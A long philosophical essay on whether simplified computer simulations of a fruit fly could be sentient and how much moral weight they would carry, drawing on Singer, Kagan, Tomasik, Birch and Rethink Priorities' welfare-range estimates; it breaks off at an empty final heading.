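An animal can do well on one dimension and badly on another, so species have different profiles instead of places in a ranking.

The same approach suits simulations, because a programmer can choose what to cut. If one version of the fly has fewer distinctions and less unity than another, and isn't richer in any other way, it has less experience. But suppose one programmer keeps every neuron for smell and cuts most of their connections to the rest of the brain, while another merges half of those neurons and keeps the connections. The first fly might have a rich sense of smell that is separate from everything else it feels, and the second a cruder one that is part of a single experience. There may be no answer to which fly has less experience overall.

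## If sentience comes in degrees or has borderline cases, does moral status follow it?

A simulated fly that feels less than another doesn't necessarily have a lower moral status. In a review of recent books on which beings matter morally, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say that nobody knows whether consciousness comes in degrees or what the ethical implications are. Learning whether sentience is graded wouldn't settle whether moral status is, because each could be graded or all-or-nothing. The table gives an example of each combination.

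| | Status comes in degrees | Status is all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience comes in degrees | A coarser fly feels less pain, and the pain it does feel also counts for less | A coarser fly feels less pain, but an equally strong pain would count the same in any fly |
| Sentience is all-or-nothing | Two flies are both fully sentient, but the one that can learn has a higher status | One simplification ends both the fly's experience and its moral status |

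Suppose a coarser simulation of a fly feels pain a tenth as strong as a more detailed one does. If all sentient beings have equal moral status, relieving the coarser fly's pain matters a tenth as much. If the coarser fly also has only a tenth of the moral status, relieving its pain matters a hundredth as much. Anyone who discounts a simple creature's pain twice needs one reason to think the pain is weaker and another to think the creature's status is lower.

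### Do equal pains count equally?

On the unitarian view, moral status has no degrees. Peter Singer, its best-known defender, holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration. Two pains of the same intensity and duration are therefore equally bad, even if a person feels one and a mouse feels the other. Singer still thinks a person dying of cancer probably suffers more than a mouse would, because the person remembers more and anticipates what will happen. For him, greater mental powers matter only because they change how much a being has to gain or lose.

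Shelly Kagan defends the hierarchical view, on which moral status itself comes in degrees. He thinks a being's status depends on its capacities for welfare (having a life that can go well or badly) and for rational choice. Both capacities come in degrees, so he expects beings with more of them to count for more, unless there is some special reason why they shouldn't. On this view, the same improvement in welfare matters more in a dog than in a fly.

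Kagan supports this with an argument about equality. Suppose a mouse's life can reach at best 10 on some scale of welfare, and a person's can reach 100. One mouse is at 9 and one person is at 10. Someone who gives priority to the worse off, and thinks mice and people have equal status, should help the mouse first, even though its life is almost as good as a mouse's life can be. Kagan can't take this conclusion seriously. He avoids it by adjusting for status before comparing how well off the two are.

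Simulations make the problem worse. A crudely simulated fly whose welfare could never rise above 1 would always be among the worst off, however well it was doing for a fly of its kind. But a unitarian could give up priority for the worse off, so the example doesn't refute equal status.

Unitarians and hierarchists often agree in practice, because more complex animals usually have more to lose. They disagree about a crude simulation in intense pain, which is possible if simplicity doesn't make pain mild. If the point-neuron fly, model C, could feel a burn exactly as badly as a dog does, Singer's principle would give the two burns equal weight, while Kagan would give the fly's burn less. Singer's answer seems better here, since it is hard to see why a pain should matter less because the one who feels it can't reason or plan. Kagan's view also threatens equality among people, who differ in their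 capacity for rational choice.

### A minimum that some beings pass

A common defence of equality among people bases it on a property that everyone above some minimum has equally. John Rawls compared this to being inside a circle. All the points inside are equally inside, even though some are nearer the centre. Rawls thought that everyone with at least a minimal capacity for a sense of justice is owed equal justice, even though some people have much more of this capacity than others.

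Someone could say the same about sentience. Every simulated fly that passed the minimum would then have full moral status, even if a more detailed fly had much richer experience.

Kagan's challenge is to explain why differences above the minimum don't matter at all when a tiny difference at the minimum matters so much. The best answer is probably to set the minimum at having any good or bad feelings, since a being without them can't suffer. But if sentience has borderline cases, some flies neither clearly have moral status nor clearly lack it.

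The jump at the edge of sentience may also be less dramatic than it sounds. Full status gives a barely sentient fly's interests equal consideration, but doesn't make those interests large. If the simplest sentient fly could feel only faint discomfort, people would owe it very little. What people owed would jump sharply only if feelings were already intense when they first appeared.

### A boulder and a grain of sand

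Brian Tomasik argues that very simple programs matter slightly. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, discusses programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring a numerical reward. His argument has four steps:

1. Sentience, and moral importance with it, comes in degrees. It depends on how many operations relevant to wellbeing a mind performs, and how complex they are.
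2. These programs perform simplified versions of operations that animals use to learn from reward and punishment.
3. Those operations are relevant to wellbeing.
4. The programs therefore deserve a very small but nonzero amount of moral consideration.

To support the first step, Tomasik compares minds to faces. People see faces in clouds and toast, more or less clearly depending on how many facial features are there. He thinks people similarly judge whether something is sentient from a cluster of features, such as learning, flexible behaviour and being able to report an inner life. A system can have some of these and lack others.

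One of Tomasik's examples is a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. It picks out whichever reading is furthest from its usual level of reward, broadcasts it to the rest of the program, and keeps a record that it can report later. This satisfies a rough outline of workspace theory. Tomasik considers the robot marginally sentient, though most people would say it isn't sentient.

He also argues that if sentience had switched on during evolution, two completely unconscious parents must once have had a fully conscious child. He finds this implausible because children differ only slightly from their parents and small changes rarely transform how a brain works. This is a reason to doubt that sentience switched on, though not a strong one, because a small change can have a large effect near a bifurcation.

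Tomasik's *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?* extends the argument to characters that a game controls. Some of these track their injuries as a number of "hit points" and choose actions that protect that number. He suggests that if human sentience is a boulder, theirs might be a grain of sand. Model E, the fly made of a few rules, is much like these characters.

He imagines that being shot is terrible for a game character, not a tiny pain like a pinprick. The character would give up almost anything to avoid it if it could make such choices. He gives the injury little moral weight only because the character is so simple.

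Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that suffering matters only above some intensity T. He first checks whether S, how much a being suffers by its own standards, is greater than T. If it is, he counts the suffering as w × S, where w is the moral weight he gives the being for its complexity. For example, if T is 10, the suffering of a character with S = 100 and w = 0.001 is above the threshold and counts as 0.1. If he multiplied by w before checking, the result of 0.1 would be below T, and the character's suffering would count for nothing.

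This brings Tomasik closer to Kagan than to Singer, since he gives suffering less weight in a simpler being even when it is equally severe by each being's own standards. But he doesn't think these weights are facts that people could discover. In his view, pain has no objective magnitude, and people decide how much consciousness to see in a physical system. Moral status then follows sentience almost automatically, because judging how sentient something is already involves deciding how much to care about it.

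### Is the scale arbitrary, and where does it end?

The obvious objection is that a scale like this could be drawn up in any number of ways. One that Tomasik mentions, without adopting it, is Robert Freitas's "sentience quotient":

SQ = log₁₀(I / M)

Here I is the number of bits a brain processes per second and M is its mass in kilograms. If a programmer moved a simulated fly to an equally fast computer with a tenth of the mass, the fly's score would rise by 1, although nothing would have changed for the fly. Tomasik prefers to combine many tests, though someone still has to decide how much each one counts, because a trivial program can be written to pass any single test.

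He accepts that this decision is arbitrary, and calls his greater concern for complex and intelligent beings a prejudice. This is consistent, but if the weights are only choices, a person who gives no weight to game characters, or even to dogs, isn't making a mistake. Someone who thinks indifference to dogs is a mistake could still believe in a continuum of sentience, but would have to say that the right weights exist and are just hard to find.

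Another objection is that the scale has no clear stopping point. John Searle argued that if people stop distinguishing real goals from apparent ones, they will have to say that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth. Searle thought this absurd, but Tomasik accepts that everything has goals to some degree. He allows that people moved by goal-directed behaviour might care a tiny amount about search engines and corporations. He is unsure whether replaying a video of a painful death when nobody is watching is very slightly wrong. He suggests that a game character differs from a video because it would have reacted differently if someone had hit it in a different place.

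A gradualist doesn't have to go this far, because a quantity that shrinks gradually can still reach zero. Paint samples can change from green to blue in steps too small to see, and the last sample may contain no green at all. In the same way, a million small simplifications could lead from a fly that has moral status to a set of rules that has none.

For model E to have nonzero moral weight, it must keep some of whatever makes a fly matter, and resembling a fly may not be enough. A cloud can look like a face without being even partly a face. Tomasik would probably reply that having a mind is just resembling other minds in the right ways, but people who think pain is a real feature of the world, whatever anyone calls it, have no reason to agree.

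### Four ways to treat a borderline fly

Suppose it is indeterminate whether model C is sentient, so no further discovery would settle the question. A laboratory wants to use the model in an experiment that would badly hurt a living animal.

The laboratory is in a similar position to the executor of a will that leaves £1,000 to each of a man's bald nephews, when one nephew is borderline bald. The executor could pay that nephew nothing, the full amount or part of it, or say that the will doesn't settle what he should get. In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Birch (2022) examines similar options for animals whose consciousness is indeterminate.

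The laboratory could give model C's interests no weight, which would limit moral demands to clear cases. But it is neither true nor false that the experiment hurts someone, and this policy treats model C exactly like a pocket calculator, which clearly isn't sentient. The policy also creates an abrupt change of its own, because the last clearly sentient fly gets full consideration and the first borderline one gets none.

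Another option is to count model C in full. Birch thinks there is a strong case for caution when an animal's sentience is merely unknown and people may be causing it extreme suffering, and he considers extending this to indeterminate cases. Caution makes less sense there, because it protects against harms that people can't see, and nobody could later discover that model C had been suffering. The policy also ignores a difference that seems important, since it would give someone who could save either a clearly conscious animal or model C from torture no reason to choose the animal.

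Giving borderline cases full moral status would also be demanding. In *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, Birch (2026) defends his view that granting robust rights to individual insects is untenable. If people can't live with such rights for real flies, they can hardly grant them to borderline simulations. But people can deny a fly robust rights and still give its interests some weight.

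Birch considers a version in which borderline cases count in full, except that a clearly conscious being's interests always come first when the two conflict. Under this version, a mouse's mild itch would outrank any amount of torture for model C.

Giving model C proportional weight avoids this extreme. Birch describes a policy that gives extra weight to clearly conscious animals without always putting them first. Its main attraction is that what people owe can change gradually as the models get simpler.

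It is hard to decide what fraction of full weight a borderline simulation's interests should get. Even if "model C is sentient" is true to degree 0.6, it doesn't follow that its interests should count at 60%, because a degree of truth doesn't measure how strong a pain is. If "sentient" can acceptably be made precise in many ways, the fraction depends on how much weight each of them gets, and there is no agreed method for assigning those weights. If the word instead has an exact boundary that nobody can find, the fraction depends on the probability that model C falls inside it.

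Finally, the laboratory could say that there is no fact about what it owes model C. This follows most directly from taking model C's sentience to be indeterminate, but the laboratory still has to decide whether to run the experiment. Birch adapts a principle from the philosopher Robert Williams that a choice is permissible unless it is definitely wrong. Under this principle, the laboratory may treat model C as sentient or as not sentient, as long as it treats similar cases the same way afterwards. Another laboratory could make the opposite choice about an identical fly, and neither would be at fault.

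A shared rule would avoid that inconsistency. In *Sentience and the science-policy nexus*, Birch (2025) says his book *The Edge of Sentience* is about what to do when a decision forces people to draw a "pragmatic line" between sentient and non-sentient beings. Such a line can be useful without marking a real boundary, just as a voting age of 18 can be useful even though people don't suddenly mature on that birthday.

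If only a narrow range of simulations is borderline, counting them roughly in proportion seems the best of these policies. Even if we choose the fraction badly, we avoid treating model C exactly like a dog or exactly like a calculator.

### What if most cases are borderline?

The range of borderline cases might be wide. Birch distinguishes the mild indeterminacy of a gradual series from a radical kind that could affect most animals. He begins with the principle that the interests of a being that consciously experiences what happens to them deserve higher priority than those of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. He leaves open whether beings without consciousness matter at all. Applying his principle requires knowing what "conscious" refers to.

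Birch argues that for many materialists this question has no answer. He builds on David Papineau's point that "conscious" may refer either to a function, such as broadcasting information in a workspace, or to the neural mechanism that performs it in mammals. In people, the function and the mechanism always occur together, so no one can tell from their own experience which one the word refers to.

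Birds, fish, octopuses and insects may share the function, but they probably lack the mechanism. If so, it would be indeterminate whether any of them is conscious, and a living fly would be no clearer a case than its molecular simulation.

The policies that seemed tolerable for a few borderline flies now look much worse. Birch imagines birds that evolve human-level thought and form their own concept of consciousness by examining their own experiences. If people may discount every being without mammalian neurons, these birds may discount people for lacking bird neurons. Giving extra weight to clearly conscious beings has the same problem, because it favours those who happen to share one's own kind of brain. Counting all unclear cases in full avoids this problem, but it requires denying that the difference between clear and unclear cases matters.

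In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer concludes from arguments of this kind that consciousness probably has no special moral significance. He complains that philosophers use sentience as a "magic bullet" to sort creatures into those that matter greatly and those that matter less or not at all, while disagreeing about what sentience is. He compares them to people who agree that they must obey the will of God but disagree about what it is or who can know it.

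Rabbits illustrate his argument. Their brains broadcast information in a way that resembles human broadcasting in some respects and not in others. People can't tell from their own experience how much resemblance consciousness requires, and perhaps nothing else can settle it. If so, a sharp moral line between conscious and unconscious creatures would depend on an arbitrary decision about how to use the word "conscious".

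Kammerer would rather base animal ethics on what animals want, and he warns against replacing sentience with another property that divides creatures into two classes. This warning matters because wanting has unclear cases too. For example, it is hardly easier to tell whether a fly simulated with point neurons wants to leave a hot surface than whether the surface hurts it.

### Can sentience keep its moral role?

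Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, replies that materialists have to accept only limited indeterminacy, and that this is compatible with using sentience to determine moral status. He defends the importance of consciousness by pointing out that patients have anaesthetics largely so that they won't feel the surgery, and that pain processing nobody feels doesn't seem nearly as bad as pain.

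Dung also points out that sentience could be one of several properties that matter for moral status, so the others could settle what people owe a creature whose sentience was unclear. But he acknowledges that if most of the disputed animals and machines were unclear cases, sentience would contribute very little to their status.

Kammerer's second argument doesn't depend on borderline cases. People are sure pain is bad because it seems obviously bad when they feel it. But materialists have to say that introspection misrepresents what pain is, so he thinks they have less reason to trust it about how much pain matters. Dung replies that materialism gives no reason to expect introspection to be unreliable about that. In a later reply, Kammerer maintains that the special significance of consciousness is "still very much under threat".

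The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests reducing the indeterminacy by taking "conscious" to refer to whichever property explains the successful predictions people make with it. For example, people are much more likely to remember seeing something if they saw it consciously. Birch doubts that this can decide whether that property is the function or the neural mechanism, because each explains the prediction equally well at its own level. Evidence from insects or robots can't settle this, since using it would assume that they are conscious.

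However, Birch thinks Shea's idea may help to choose between coarser and finer descriptions of the function. "Conscious" might refer to having any kind of workspace, or only to having one organised like the human workspace. The right description would include just enough detail to explain how consciousness is connected with memory and imagination. This result is more useful to someone simplifying a simulated fly, because it suggests that details which make no difference to such connections can be left out without affecting whether the fly is conscious, provided that consciousness is a matter of function at all.

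The argument from indeterminacy also assumes that moral status can't be indeterminate for a wide range of beings. According to Dung, the worry is that people's obligations would otherwise depend on arbitrary decisions about how to use a word. But many moral words, such as "cruel" and "negligent", have a wide range of unclear cases, and people can still recognise clear cruelty. Similarly, torturing a person is wrong whether "conscious" refers to the function or to the neurons, because people have both.

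The argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that suffering matters in clear cases, but good reason not to expect moral status to begin at an exact level of detail. Simulated flies have no neurons, so a researcher could know exactly how each model works and still have to decide how much moral weight to give models that perform the same function as neurons.

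## What do moral-weight estimates for simple animals say about simulated ones?

No one seems to have published a moral weight for a simulated fly. The closest figures are for farmed animals and come from Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which ran from May 2021 to October 2022. *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) reports results for eleven species, including bees, silkworms and black soldier flies.

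Each figure is an estimate of an animal's welfare range, the distance between the best and worst states it can be in at a given time, with a person's range set at 1. The project assumes that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect welfare, and it follows Singer in counting equal amounts of welfare equally. A chicken's figure of about a third compares how intense its experiences can be at a given moment with a person's, and it ignores lifespan, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person.

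### From a checklist to a number

No instrument measures the intensity of pain, so Rethink Priorities started with what good and bad feelings might be for, such as marking what matters, comparing options and learning from mistakes. It then searched the scientific literature for more than a hundred traits, called proxies, that might vary with how well an animal does these things. They include avoiding a food that once made the animal ill, caring for young, and dropping a habit that no longer brings a reward. Some are physiological, such as how fast a light can flicker before it looks steady to the animal.

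Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes how the project turned these findings into numbers:

1. Reviewers judged whether each species had each trait, and the project converted their verdicts into probabilities. "Likely yes" became a probability between 75% and 100%, and "unknown" became zero.
2. A program used these probabilities to draw a yes or no for every trait, and repeated this 10,000 times.
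3. It added up the yeses in each run, counting a trait five times if the team was confident that it mattered.
4. A formula turned the total into a score, which the program divided by the score of a person, assumed to have every trait.

The choice of formula greatly affects an animal's estimated welfare range. An animal with 40% of the human total has a welfare range of 0.4 if the formula uses the total directly, but 0.064 if the formula cubes it. Another formula divides the total for traits linked to feeling by the total for cognitive traits, so a simple animal can score higher than a person. The published figures give equal weight to eight models of this kind and a ninth based on neuron counts. They also include an adjustment for how fast a flicker each animal can detect, in case animals that see faster have more experience per second.

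Finally, the project multiplied each range by the probability that the animal is sentient. It started from estimates three researchers had published in 2019 and updated them using a separate checklist. Some proxies count for little here because unconscious processes in people show them too. Duffy compares an animal's total with the total for those processes and takes the fourth root of the ratio to reduce its effect. An animal with twice the total therefore gets a factor of only about 1.19. Duffy calls the choice of a fourth root somewhat arbitrary.

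Fruit flies have an estimated probability of sentience but no welfare range, because they weren't among the eleven species for which welfare ranges were estimated. The checklist only raised their median probability from 0.309 to 0.329, so the figure mostly reflects what three people thought in 2019.

The table gives some of the results from January 2023, after the adjustment for sentience. The zeros are rounded.

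| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |

These intervals are very wide, and they would be wider if they accounted for doubts about the method itself. Rethink Priorities calls the numbers placeholders. Its medians imply that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, which it finds implausible. It is more willing to defend rough comparisons. For example, it gives a 60% probability that these invertebrates, if sentient, have welfare ranges within a factor of 100 of those of the vertebrates it studied.

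The evidence behind these estimates is patchy. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* notes that researchers rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait, and that many of the least understood traits are emotional.

### The 2024 revision

The project published its final results in the book *Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer 2024), and its leader has since said that the team endorses only those results. The book uses fewer models than the project's earlier work, giving 60% of the weight to a simple sum of proxies, 30% to a model based on neurophysiology, and 10% to the assumption that every sentient animal has the same welfare range as a person.

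The book's mean estimates, as quoted in later online debates, are 0.40 for chickens, 0.27 for shrimp and 0.073 for black soldier flies. According to Duffy, the 2023 means were 0.19 for shrimp and 0.044 for black soldier flies, so the mean estimates for both animals less than doubled. The book's means are almost nine times the 2023 median for shrimp and between five and six times the median for black soldier flies, but the 2023 means were already much higher than the medians because a few models gave large values.

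That change, between estimates by the same team for the same animals, is much smaller than the disagreement between methods. The web page for *Weighing Animal Welfare* describes the book's results as tentative and "proof-of-concept".

### Counting neurons

A simpler method is to divide an animal's number of neurons by a person's, which is roughly 86 billion. This gives a welfare range of 0.0024 for a chicken and 0.000004 for a black soldier fly.

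Neuron counts have some advantages. Anatomists can count neurons without interpreting an animal's behaviour, and an animal can't score highly just because it happens to resemble a person. If pain is a physical quantity, a bit like electric charge, we would also naturally expect more of it where there is more tissue to produce it.

Nobody has shown that pain scales with the number of neurons. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but most of them are in the cerebellum and mainly help to control its huge body. It would be odd to conclude that a burn hurts an elephant three times as much as a person. Neuron counts also measure a brain's size much better than how its parts work together, which is central to most theories of consciousness. Rethink Priorities adds that some ways of using neuron counts would raise its estimates for invertebrates.

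Between a plain count and no count at all, there are many possibilities. A welfare range might grow with the number of neurons but more slowly, which we can write as

welfare range = (animal's neurons / human neurons)ᵏ

One critic of the project finds that k = 0.19 fits the book's figures well, although those figures already include the probability of sentience. The critic considers any k from 0 to 2 reasonable, and has also suggested a compromise, the geometric mean of the proxy estimate and the neuron ratio. The table applies these ideas to a black soldier fly.

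| Method | Result for a black soldier fly (human = 1) |
|---|---|
| k = 0, neurons make no difference | 1 |
| k = 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Proxies, mean from the 2024 book | 0.073 |
| Proxies, median from 2023 | 0.013 |
| Geometric mean of the 2023 median and the neuron ratio | 0.0002 |
| k = 1, the plain neuron ratio | 0.000004 |
| k = 2 | 0.00000000002 |

The 2023 median is about 3,000 times the plain neuron ratio, which doesn't allow for the chance that the fly isn't sentient. Multiplying the ratio by Duffy's median probability of sentience, 0.218, widens the gap to about 15,000 times. The methods also rank insects differently. Silkworms have more neurons than black soldier flies, but their 2023 median is less than a sixth as large.

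Including neuron counts in an average does little to settle this. When Duffy added them as a ninth model, the black soldier fly's mean fell only from 0.05 to 0.044, because a model that gives almost zero can lower the mean by no more than its share of the weight. Even with 90% of the weight on neuron counts, the mean would still be about 0.005. It is also unclear whether averaging rival methods makes sense at all, a question that leads to the two-envelopes problem.

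### Unlikely to feel, or feeling very little?

A small moral weight can reflect a low probability of sentience, a small welfare range, or both. In the 2023 figures, a black soldier fly's median moral weight is about 77 times smaller than a person's. Its probability of sentience accounts for a factor of between four and five, and its welfare range for a factor of roughly 17, though medians don't multiply exactly. If welfare range is instead assumed to be proportional to neuron count, it accounts for a factor of 250,000.

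In online debates during 2025 and 2026, researchers and donors disagreed about whether a tiny brain should mainly lower the estimated probability that an animal feels anything or the estimated strength of its feelings. Some argued that it should mainly lower the probability. They took the strength of a pain to depend on what it does for the animal, such as how completely it takes over the animal's attention. A shrimp might have nothing that plays this role. But if it does, its pain could take over its attention as completely as a person's does, despite its few neurons.

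Others preferred to assume that animals are sentient and let the welfare range shrink with brain size. They distrusted averages that include models in which brain size hardly matters, because people tend to give every model on a list a sizeable weight, even with little reason to. If a class of seven-year-olds were asked whether gravity weakens with the second, twentieth or two-hundredth power of distance, they would probably give all three answers some support, and averaging their answers would produce an absurd law of gravity.

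A third group thought the evidence too weak to support either view. Not knowing the ratio of a shrimp's welfare range to a person's isn't a reason to assume it is close to one or close to zero.

This caution seems right. A simple mind doesn't necessarily have mild feelings, so a small brain isn't a good reason to assign an animal a tiny welfare range, though that doesn't show the range is large. It is easier to argue that small brains make sentience less likely, because most theories of sentience require some mechanism that a small enough brain would lack.

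Critics also applied the project's scoring to nematodes and bacteria and got figures far higher than almost anyone would expect. Rethink Priorities replied that it hadn't designed the models for organisms whose probability of sentience is extremely low, and that it had no exact cut-off for "extremely low".

Such a limit is needed because of how the traits are scored. "Likely no" stands for a probability between 0 and 25%, or 12.5% on average. On the simple sum, an organism that got "likely no" for every trait would have an eighth of a person's welfare range, while one that nobody had studied would get zero. Small probabilities for many traits can add up to a substantial score, which is clearly a problem for the crudest simulations.

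### Which proxies survive in a simulation?

Neuron counts are the easiest measure to apply to simulations, at least to model C, the point-neuron brain. Its 127,400 simulated neurons are about 0.0000015 of a person's total. A detailed model B of the same brain would have the same count, so what happens inside a neuron makes no difference to the estimate.

Model D, the trained controller, has no fly neurons to count. Engineers chose how many units to put in its artificial networks, and could often get much the same walking from a larger or smaller network. A count also depends on choices such as whether to include the thousands of units in Minnick and colleagues' network that aren't labelled as neurons. A programmer could replace each unit with ten that share its work, multiplying the simulated fly's estimated moral weight by ten without changing anything it does. Neuron counts may be a rough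 guide in animals because extra neurons use energy and evolution tends to remove useless ones, but nothing similar limits the number of units in a program.

Behavioural proxies have a different weakness. A behaviour is evidence of sentience only if it is more likely in a sentient system than in a non-sentient one. Suppose 80% of sentient animals and 20% of other animals would learn to avoid a place where they had been injured. Observing this in a new species would quadruple the odds that it is sentient. But if programmers train a controller until it avoids the place, it will do so whether or not it is sentient, so the behaviour leaves the odds unchanged.

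This applies to most of what model D does, since its makers rewarded it for moving like recorded flies. It applies less to model C, because nobody trained that network to feed or groom, so its correct predictions are evidence that it shares some of the fly's mechanisms. A checklist could still mislead, since a reviewer looking for learned avoidance might credit Minnick and colleagues' uncorrected flies with it, although the odour they avoided had never accompanied the punishment.

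For a model that copies a fly's brain, it makes more sense to start with the evidence about real flies and then ask what the copying lost:

P(the copy is sentient) = P(real flies are sentient) × P(the copy keeps what matters, if they are)

Multiplying Duffy's median of 0.329 for fruit flies by an even chance that model C keeps what matters gives about one in six. The second factor depends on disputed questions about functional organisation, ion channels and living tissue, which counting behaviours can't settle. The formula doesn't help with model D because the controller doesn't copy the brain, so any sentience it had would have to arise independently.

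Physiological proxies may have no counterpart in a program. Biologists test whether morphine makes an animal slower to react to heat, but model C leaves out the long-range chemical signals through which such a drug could act. If the model failed this test, that would only confirm that its programmers had omitted this chemistry. If they added a variable called "morphine" that weakened responses, passing would be equally uninformative. Flicker does have a counterpart, but its value depends on whether it is measured in real time or simulated time. The real-time value would double on a computer twice as fast, although the simulated fly's experience would contain nothing new.

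A welfare range is also less definite for a simulation. In its earlier work on comparing species, Rethink Priorities limits an animal's capacity for welfare to what is normal for its kind. If genetic engineers could produce a pig capable of enormous pleasure, we would learn nothing from it about how much welfare ordinary pigs can have. A program has no such natural limits. Anyone can raise the strength per synapse in model C, and if that intensified its feelings, its welfare range would depend on which settings count as normal. The settings that best match a living fly are a sensible choice, but nothing in the program makes them the normal ones.

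Evidence that an animal lacks a trait is rare, but a reviewer who reads model E's code can see that it stores no memories. The reviewer could then enter a definite "no" instead of "likely no", which would keep small doubts from adding up to an eighth of a person's welfare range.

### A scoring method built for digital systems

Rethink Priorities has since built a model that estimates the probability of consciousness in digital systems and other subjects. It said at the start of the project that it wanted to apply lessons from its work on animals. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) have so far applied the model to chatbots, chickens and people, and they name insects and whole-brain emulations as possible future subjects.

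The model starts with 206 indicators, such as whether a system is made of carbon compounds or represents itself. These provide evidence about 20 broader features, such as attention and intelligence. The model uses 13 "stances" on consciousness, from workspace theory to the view that conscious systems resemble living things. Each stance determines how strongly the features count as evidence of consciousness. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each indicator, and the model calculates the probability that the system is conscious under each stance. It then averages the results, giving more weight to the stances that a panel of 13 experts found more plausible.

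Every system starts with the same one-in-six probability of being conscious, which Shiller and colleagues chose partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. They trust the strength of the evidence more than the final probabilities. For chickens, the evidence multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 4.6, which raises the probability from one in six to 48%. A starting probability of one in two would rise to 82%.

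Among the fly models, model D would probably rate higher than model C without a body under a stance based on using sensory feedback to control a body and reach goals, at least if a simulated body counts. Model C would probably rate higher under a stance based on similarity to living organisms, because its wiring comes from a fly. Publishing both results would be more informative than publishing a single average, which might make the two models look alike.

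The method can't supply a welfare range, because it doesn't estimate how intense an experience is. It also treats consciousness as either present or absent. Shiller and colleagues suggest that people who reject this assumption might read the output as the degree to which a system is determinately conscious, or as the expected amount of some graded quality. But these readings aren't interchangeable, and calculations designed for a probability may not suit either of them.

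A more important limitation for simulations is that the model assumes indicators are independent once the feature they point to is known. Shiller and colleagues compare the risk of counting the same evidence twice to checking a newspaper story by buying a second copy of the same paper. Model D's ways of walking all come from one training process, so ten lifelike details of its gait would be much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten independent ones.

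The method could be adapted to deal with trained behaviour. It already has a setting called "demandingness", which reflects how rarely systems without consciousness have a given feature. The link between an indicator and a feature now starts with the same strength for every system, but researchers scoring simulations could set that starting strength according to how each simulation was made. Walking would then count for almost nothing in model D, while a response that nobody had trained or written into model C could still count as evidence.

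## How is expected moral weight calculated when sentience is uncertain?

A probability of sentience isn't yet a moral weight. Expected moral weight combines the two in a sum over rival hypotheses (h₁, h₂ and so on), where w is the weight the being would have under each:

expected moral weight = P(h₁) × w₁ + P(h₂) × w₂ + … + P(hₙ) × wₙ

The hypotheses have to cover every possibility without overlapping, so that their probabilities add up to 1.

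Let a real fly's moral weight be 1. Suppose, for illustration, that model C, the point-neuron fly, has a 50% chance of feeling nothing, a 30% chance of feeling things half as strongly as a real fly, and a 20% chance of feeling them just as strongly. If equal feelings count equally, model C's expected weight is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35. The same sum can include both threshold and graded hypotheses. How much a real fly matters compared with a person is a separate question, which researchers have tried to answer in published estimates for insects.

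### Three rules for uncertain sentience

Multiplying by a probability is only one way to deal with doubt. Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares three rules:

- An incautionary rule permits people to treat a being as non-sentient when they aren't sure.
- A precautionary rule requires them to treat it as sentient.
- An expected value rule requires them to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were.

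If model C has a 40% chance of having a fly's full weight, these rules give it a weight of 0, 1 and 0.4.

Sebo finds the incautionary rule the least plausible. Someone who shoots into a bush with a 40% chance of a person behind it can't excuse this by pointing out that the bush was probably empty. Sebo concludes that people ought to treat many beings as having at least partial moral status, and that morality is more demanding and leaves people more clueless than they might have thought. On the expected value rule, "partial" describes how people should treat a being they are unsure about, though the being itself may have full moral status or none.

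Choosing between precaution and expected value is harder. A strict precautionary rule treats a 1% chance of sentience like certainty, even when a clearly sentient being's interests are also at stake. The rule also needs a minimum probability, since hardly anything has a chance of exactly zero. Sebo and Long (2023), in *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030*, argue that people have a duty to extend moral consideration to any being with a "non-negligible" chance of being conscious, which they think will include some AI systems by 2030. Wherever the minimum is set, strict precaution gives full protection to a being just above it and none to a being just below. The expected value rule avoids this jump, but it can let huge numbers of beings with tiny probabilities of sentience dominate a decision.

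Birch takes a less numerical approach. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* quotes his principle that it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for a "sentience candidate" without considering which precautions would be proportionate. He expects reasonable people to disagree about what is proportionate, but thinks they should settle on a policy instead of putting it off indefinitely. This avoids the need for exact probabilities that nobody can justify. But if the interests of two candidates conflict, someone still has to compare how likely each is to suffer and how badly, which is a rough expected value calculation.

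### An unknown threshold can look like gradual fading

On the simplest threshold view, each model in the million-step series, from the molecular fly to the one made of a few rules, has either full moral weight or none. But people who hold this view don't know where the threshold is, so the expected weight they assign can still fall gradually from one model to the next.

Suppose they are sure that the last sentient model is somewhere between 400,000 and 900,000, and they think every position in that range is equally likely. Model 600,000 is sentient if the last sentient model comes at that point or later, which has a probability of 300,000 in 500,000, or 60%. Its expected weight is therefore 0.6. By the same reasoning, model 750,000 has an expected weight of 0.3. In general,

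expected weight of model n = full weight × P(the last sentient model is n or later)

Someone else might hold a graded view on which the actual weight falls steadily from 1 at model 400,000 to 0 at model 900,000. The two people would disagree about what model 600,000 is like, but both would give it an expected weight of 0.6, as would someone undecided between their views.

Tomasik argues for giving simple learning programs slight moral weight. His case is strongest if sentience comes in degrees, but he adds that people who think sentience is all-or-nothing should still assign a nonzero probability to these programs having experiences that matter.

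A threshold view's expected weights match a graded curve only if its defender's uncertainty about which model is the last sentient one is spread out in the right way. If the defender were sure that the last sentient model was between models 599,000 and 601,000, the expected weights would fall from 1 to 0 within those 2,000 steps.

### The same average with different risks

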